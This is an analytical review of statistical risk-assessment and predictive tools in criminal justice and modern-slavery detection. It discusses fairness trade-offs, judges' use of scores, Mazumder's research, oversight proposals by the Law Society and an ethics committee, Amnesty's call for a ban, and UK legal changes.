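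The question in the title of Mazumder's 2019 panel, "Fairness to Whom?", therefore has several reasonable answers. False positives can harm defendants who would not reoffend, while false negatives can harm future victims. A judge needs a score of 7 to indicate the same risk for every defendant. Kent and colleagues consider this property, calibration, critically important because without it practitioners would have to guess how to adjust each score. They also argue that the acceptable balance of errors depends on the decision. Extra false positives may be tolerable if a high score leads to protection from domestic abuse, but not if it keeps someone in custody before trial.

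All of these calculations use recorded base rates. In the hypothetical town, both groups offended at the same rate, and only their arrest rates differed. If developers could train and test a model on true offending there, the conflict between fairness measures could disappear. How much of the real conflict would disappear depends on how much of the recorded difference between groups comes from policing.

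In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used causal methods on the COMPAS dataset to separate the racial bias already in the data from the bias that a model adds, and found that common models made the bias worse. They also dispute the usual view that fairness constraints, which adjust a model until its results meet a chosen measure of fairness, must make it less accurate. They argue that if accuracy is measured by rearrest, part of the apparent loss of accuracy may be a reduced ability to predict biased enforcement. Their argument shows why the loss may be overstated, but it can't establish the true loss because, as they acknowledge, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes.

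### How officials use a score

Even a well-calibrated score can have little effect on judges' decisions, or the wrong effect. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) collects examples from the US. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia tended to override recommendations to release people, so the tools did not produce large and lasting reductions in detention. In Cook County, Illinois, judges departed from the tool's recommendation 85% of the time and released far fewer people than it advised. Judges in Broward County, Florida, treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants when both scored just above a threshold.

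Officials can also change what a risk tool recommends for a given score. According to Green, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its tool in 2017 to recommend detention in every case. Checking the underlying predictions would not have revealed the change.

Developers make some of these choices earlier. The designers of Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool deliberately accepted more overestimates of risk, which they called "cautious errors", to avoid "dangerous errors" that missed high-risk people. Kent and colleagues see this as a value judgement that police should make openly.

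### Whether better measurement is enough

Kent and colleagues argue for repairing these tools. Police and courts have to assess risk somehow, they say, and the alternative is unaided human judgement, which is also biased and much harder to audit. They cite an analysis of 31 studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgement, and say the evidence generally favours the tools. They accept that developers can't eliminate bias, but conclude that an imperfect tool is often better than none.

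The weak point in this argument is that success is often measured by new arrests or convictions, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. A tool might therefore beat a judge partly because it better predicts whom the police will arrest. Kent and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy here means correctly predicting recorded outcomes.

Green's main objection would still apply even if researchers solved this problem. Green distinguishes two sources of unequal scores. "Human Bias" distorts the data, as when heavy policing makes one group's reoffending look more common than it is, and better measurement can correct it. "Population Inequity" is a real difference in reoffending that results from past and present discrimination, such as segregation and underfunded schools, so better measurement cannot correct it.

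Green then imagines a tool that predicts with perfect accuracy who will reoffend. It would be calibrated and would have no false positives or false negatives, so the conflict between fairness measures would disappear. But if discrimination had made reoffending more common among Black people, the tool would still label more of them high risk. A court that used this seemingly neutral score to detain people would be punishing them for the effects of discrimination.

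This argument depends on a real difference in offending, and critics of risk tools disagree about whether one exists. Green holds that Black Americans are at higher risk of committing crimes because of discrimination. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. Better measurement could remove much of the inequality in scores if they are right, but much of it would remain if Green is.

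Green also judges reforms by whether they reduce imprisonment, guided by the prison abolition movement. Readers who think courts should sometimes detain dangerous people before trial can accept the thought experiment and still want accurate scores. The thought experiment shows that accuracy alone can't justify detention, but not that defendants would be better off without the tool, because a judge without a score would still be judging people from the same unequal society. Showing that would require comparing outcomes with and without the tool. Zilka and colleagues cite such a comparison from Virginia, where judges' adoption of a tool changed neither incarceration nor crime rates and brought no evident change in racial disparities in sentencing. This result counts against reformers' promises, but it doesn't show that the tool made matters worse.

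In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson takes a position between the two sides. She thinks that removing inputs linked to race, equalising predictions and rejecting algorithms altogether are superficial or even counterproductive responses. She would rule out coercion based on risks that nobody can measure without racial distortion, and would otherwise respond to high risk with support where possible. Green also favours support over punishment, so the two disagree more about whether the prediction is worth making than about what to do for a high-risk person.

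In the UK, Oswald and Paul's *Bias* repeats an earlier warning by Oswald and Alexander Babuta that attention to biased data may distract from whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. The warning applies to research like Mazumder's. Her published aims are closer to measuring and reducing bias, since her 2019 biography lists measuring bias in justice datasets and the joint seminar offered "practical steps to reducing statistical bias". The seminar abstract recognises that bias can enter when people use a number, which is compatible with part of Green's criticism, but it does not discuss whether a court should act on an accurate prediction. No direct reply by Mazumder to Green has been found.

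## When data-driven tools may be used, and under what oversight

Mazumder openly supports one use of data science in law enforcement, combating modern slavery. The term covers forced labour, debt bondage, forced marriage and other exploitation that people can't refuse or leave because of threats, violence or deception. She told DataIQ that her team modelled pathways of exploitation to find where to intervene, so as to "either prevent or protect [people] from harms".

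Bliss and colleagues describe one such pathway in an imagined case. Drought and then flooding ruin a farming community. The families can't get a cheap loan, so some move to the city and end up in exploitative work. A model that detected the pattern early could prompt somebody to offer credit before there was a crime for the police to investigate.

In the same interview, Mazumder said that besides working on protection, her team was looking for ways to identify perpetrators, "whether they be recruiters, users or abusers". A tool that does this raises the same questions about error and fairness as any other police tool.

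### What a brick kiln can show

Mazumder gave DataIQ an estimate of 40 million people in slavery and said it came from "multiple disparate sources of data with large gaps". Khan (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a later estimate of 50 million. Victims at sea or in private homes are especially hard to count, so researchers look for visible signs instead.

Her example was Slavery from Space, a University of Nottingham project that finds brick kilns in satellite images. She called a kiln in rural India "a potential indicator of a risk of bonded labour", work that people must do to pay off a debt. Researchers have field evidence that some kilns use bonded workers, so they map the kilns and treat each one as a place where bonded labour is more likely than elsewhere.

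Suppose inspectors visit 100 randomly chosen kilns in a district and find bonded labour at 30. If satellite images show 1,000 kilns there, about 300 probably use bonded labour, but the images can't show which ones, because a kiln with bonded workers looks much the same from above as one with free workers. An image of a particular kiln therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and adds almost nothing to a case against its owner.

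The political scientist Todd Landman makes the same distinction in *Code 8.7* (Landman, Trodd and colleagues, 2019), the report of a New York conference on AI and modern slavery. He writes that the kiln work estimates the number of sites where slavery is likely and does not measure actual cases. Inspectors can still use it to decide where to go.

DataIQ also reports Mazumder's warning that combining satellite, mobile phone and transaction data can miss some people and count others twice. Undetected duplicates can greatly inflate the result when statisticians estimate a hidden population from the overlap between lists. If the police know of 100 victims, a charity knows of 80, and 20 people are on both lists, the charity knows of a fifth of the police's victims. If it also knows of a fifth of all victims, the total is 400. But if misspelt names hide half of the overlap, the estimate doubles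 to 800. The estimate is also biased if being on one list affects the chance of being on the other, as it does when the police refer victims to the charity.

Mazumder described a more intrusive method at an online event in February 2021 (listed in United Nations University's *History of Code 8.7*, 2023). Her team looked for unusual patterns in financial flows to find traffickers, according to ITU's *How AI is helping uncover modern slavery*. The article says AI can make such data easier to share when combined with privacy tools such as multi-party computation. Multi-party computation lets several banks calculate a joint result without showing one another their customers' records.

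Multi-party computation protects the records but not the customers the system wrongly flags. If 100 of a million account holders are traffickers, a system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else will flag about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags will be traffickers. An alert could justify a discreet check by a trained investigator, but not freezing an account.

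### Predicting slavery in 48 countries

Mazumder co-authored *Machine learning methods for "wicked" problems* (Lavelle-Hill, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a search for national conditions that predict slavery. The study used survey-based estimates from 48 countries for 2016 and 2018. Since 22 countries had estimates for both years, there were 70 data points. Each had 106 variables on matters such as poverty, conflict and women's rights. With more variables than data points, a model can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns.

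The team tried several ways around this problem. The most accurate one combined the 106 variables into six themes, such as armed conflict and access to resources. A decision tree then predicted each country's level of slavery using yes-or-no questions about the themes. To test it, the team left out one data point at a time, fitted the model to the other 69 and predicted the omitted one.

The best model was wrong by 0.227 percentage points on average. Guessing the median for every country would have been wrong by 0.349 points, so the model reduced the error by about a third. But the median estimate was only 0.46% of the population in slavery, so the remaining error was about half the size of a typical value. The model also tended to underestimate slavery in the countries where it was most common.

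Even these results may overstate how well the model predicts. When the team left out a country's 2018 figure, the same country's 2016 figure apparently stayed in the data, which would make the prediction easier. The team also did not hold back any data for a final test, because its main aim was explanation.

Most notably, poor physical security for women, including poor protection from domestic violence and rape, predicted more slavery mainly in places where people also lacked resources such as clean water, electricity and education. Measures of gender inequality had been excluded from earlier models because these measures overlapped too much with other variables.

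The researchers then found that other models with nearly the same accuracy gave different explanations. Access to resources was the most important theme in the best model, but democratic rule and armed conflict, which mattered little there, mattered most in three of the others. A government that relied on the best model might spend its money on water and schools, while one that relied on any of those three might put peacekeeping first.

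The models cannot establish what causes slavery. Poverty may make people easier to exploit, for example, but slavery can also make a country poorer. Lavelle-Hill and colleagues say their estimates reflect the risk of slavery more than the number of victims. The estimates are useful for deciding which countries need a closer look, but they contain no information about individual suspects.

### Mazumder's conditions for use

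At the 2019 conference, Mazumder said that AI was not a silver bullet but offered opportunities if people used it properly, according to Nadya Bliss, a security researcher at Arizona State University who wrote a chapter of the conference report. Bliss then lists uses including mapping vulnerability, predicting where exploitation may occur, and building tools for prosecutors that are "reliable and admissible in court". The list appears to summarise Mazumder's talk. Bliss also adds conditions about bias, law and the make-up of development teams, but doesn't make clear whether they are Mazumder's or her own.

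| Possible condition | Basis for attributing it to Mazumder |
|---|---|
| The work should prevent harm or protect people | Her own description of her aims, in DataIQ |
| Users should recognise that the data miss many victims | Her own description of the data, in DataIQ |
| Tools for prosecution should be reliable and admissible | Bliss's apparent summary of her talk, in Landman and colleagues |
| Developers should consider bias and the law, and work with non-technologists | Bliss's chapter in Landman and colleagues, possibly Bliss's own view |
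| People should be able to refuse the use of their data | Joint text, Bliss and colleagues |
| A court should know how often a particular examiner is wrong | Inferred from her joint fingerprint papers |

Even the two conditions she stated in her own words are weaker than they look, because she was describing what her team did and how poor the data were. She did not say that a tool without these features would be illegitimate.

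Mazumder's known positions on opacity, consent and human rights come from texts she wrote with others, though she may have spoken about them elsewhere. Bliss and colleagues warn that technologies which increase surveillance "can also undermine basic human rights". They imagine future systems that ask people every year whether their data may still be used, explain their reasoning and indicate their uncertainty. In one of their stories, a specialist called Leon can "query, probe, and challenge the system".

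However, Leon works for the organisations that run the system, and none of the stories gives the same power to a person it wrongly flags as a trafficker. In another story, a global observatory collects crime data, social media photos and video from public spaces. A survivor can agree to share her history with a charity, but it is hard to see how everyone who walks past a camera could give or refuse consent. The report calls for both wide data collection and strong individual control, but it doesn't explain which should take priority when they conflict.

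### The case for police use and the Law Society's safeguards

Police say that predictive policing helps them cut crime and send officers where they are most needed, according to Glasswings' *UK use of predictive policing is racist and should be banned* (2025), a repost of a Guardian article. A force can't patrol every street, so it has to choose among them. At the 2019 conference, Luis Fabiano de Assis, who models slavery risk in Brazil, argued that even a basic model was a better guide to such choices than intuition or unfounded assumptions. Whether a model is better depends on the quality of its data, and arrests are a poor proxy for offending.

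Veale (2019), in *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System*, would allow data-driven tools under much stricter rules. He was the lead author for a commission set up by the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales. The commission interviewed more than 75 experts. Its list of contributors includes two researchers with posts at the Alan Turing Institute, Veale and one other, but not Mazumder.

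The commission wanted police and other justice bodies to declare the lawful basis of every algorithmic system before using it. It also proposed a national register to record the data behind each system and any checks for discrimination. Researchers and journalists would get secure access to the systems, and campaign groups could complain on behalf of the people affected.

One of its examples shows why outsiders need this access. Judges in England and Wales receive reports on some offenders before sentencing, and probation staff use a reconviction score to decide how detailed the assessment should be. At one stage, short reports were for people with scores below 41%. In 2007 officials raised the threshold for "low risk" to 76%. Someone with a score of 60% could therefore get a short assessment instead of a full one, even though neither the score nor its accuracy had changed. The commission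 argued that public bodies should never leave value judgements like this to a supplier.

Secrecy can also prevent a fair trial. Sir Brian Leveson, then a senior judge, told a House of Lords committee about a company that had recovered messages from a wiped phone. Its scientist refused to explain the method to the defence, partly because it was commercially confidential and partly because criminals might learn to defeat it. The defence therefore could not test evidence that might have helped to convict its client.

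The commission wanted explanations of each system's individual decisions and of how the system works overall. Matthew Lavy, a barrister, objected that a strict requirement to explain every component would rule out most of the machine learning then in use. Mazumder's work with Lavelle-Hill raises a different difficulty. Decision trees are easy to follow, but the reasons for the same prediction may differ between equally accurate trees. A defendant who saw only one tree would learn how it worked, but not how easily the reasons could have been different under another.

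The commission itself doubted that individual rights would achieve much in criminal justice, where a defendant may have little power and no legal aid. It had similar doubts about consent, which police were relying on to take data from the phones of suspects and victims. It thought even a rape victim might not feel free to refuse. This is a serious problem for the approach in Bliss and colleagues' report, at least where the police hold the data. The Law Society's emphasis on outside scrutiny is more realistic, because it doesn't depend on objections from the person with the least power.

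### Advice from an ethics committee

West Midlands Police has had independent advice on its data projects since 2019. Its Data Ethics Committee includes academics, lay members and police representatives, and meets every three months. It reviews work by the force's data laboratory, such as a system for forecasting reoffending, and most of the committee's papers are public.

Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied the committee in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, using 26 interviews, the committee's documents and technical observations. They found that such a committee can improve police tools and officers' understanding of the ethical and legal issues. The conditions for this include visible support from the chief constable, genuine community representation, and enough time for members to understand the technology. Operational officers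 also need to explain how they will use a tool's output.

The committee has no budget or powers of its own. The chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner decide whether a project goes ahead, so the committee can't stop a tool it considers unlawful or unfair. Marion Oswald, who led the study, has chaired the committee since it began. This gave the researchers unusual access, but it also gave her an interest in the result. Their recommendations are persuasive mainly because they identify so many ways a committee can fail.

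The committee could catch problems that a public register would miss, since its members can question a project before officers use it. The register would help people outside the force, who may not know that a tool exists. A force could reasonably have both, but neither would give anyone outside the police and the commissioner's office the power to reject a project.

### Amnesty's case for a ban

Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) argues that systems which predict, profile or assess people's risk of involvement in crime breach the UK's human rights obligations and should be prohibited by law. Its central objection, as Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing* explains, is that these systems use historically biased data to send still more police attention to poor and racialised communities.

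Amnesty International's figures suggest that these tools are common. Of 45 local forces, 32 had used tools that predict crime or assess risk by place, and 11 had used tools that do so for individuals, according to Glasswings. According to an Amnesty press release, at least 33 forces had used one or both kinds. If the total was exactly 33, ten had used both. The figures include past use, so they don't show how many forces were using such a tool at the time.

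Police and their critics also disagree about whether the tools work. The Justice Gap's *Predictive policing condemned by rights group for encouraging ‘racist and discriminatory’ policing* reports research that found the tools had failed to lower crime. Since patrols affect recorded crime, a good test would compare similar areas with and without the tool, using a measure that depends less on police activity, such as hospital records for violent crime. The Cardiff Model, which Bliss and colleagues cite, maps hospital and police data together to show where violence happens.

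Amnesty's argument is strongest against tools that learn from arrests or stops and then lead to more of them. Better oversight would not remove the bias from those records, and even if it did, Green's objection to punishing people for the effects of discrimination would remain. The argument is weaker against a map of brick kilns, because satellites photograph every kiln regardless of where the police patrol, and the map directs attention more to employers than to the people they may be exploiting. Someone could therefore consistently support both the kiln project and Amnesty's ban. Mazumder has made no known statement about the ban.

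### Changes in UK law since 2019

Parliament has acted on some of the Law Society's concerns. The commission complained that the Forensic Science Regulator lacked legal powers, and the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 provided them. The regulator can now investigate a provider and stop it from doing work that puts the course of justice at risk.

Central government departments must now publish records of some of their algorithmic tools. Local police forces can publish records but don't have to, so the requirement falls well short of the register the Law Society wanted.

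The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives police more freedom to fully automate significant decisions, provided that they offer safeguards such as human review. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as race or biometrics. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The Law Society had asked Parliament to specify what the human must contribute, but the Act leaves much of that undefined.

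Most police tools described here only advise an officer, so these safeguards may not apply to them. If a custody officer looks at a risk score for ten seconds and then follows it, the force can say that a person made the decision. The suspect would have to show that the officer's involvement was not meaningful, and might never learn that there was a score.

The law on facial recognition is also still unsettled. The Law Society's commission found in 2019 that some police use of the technology lacked a clear lawful basis, and the Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework in December 2025.
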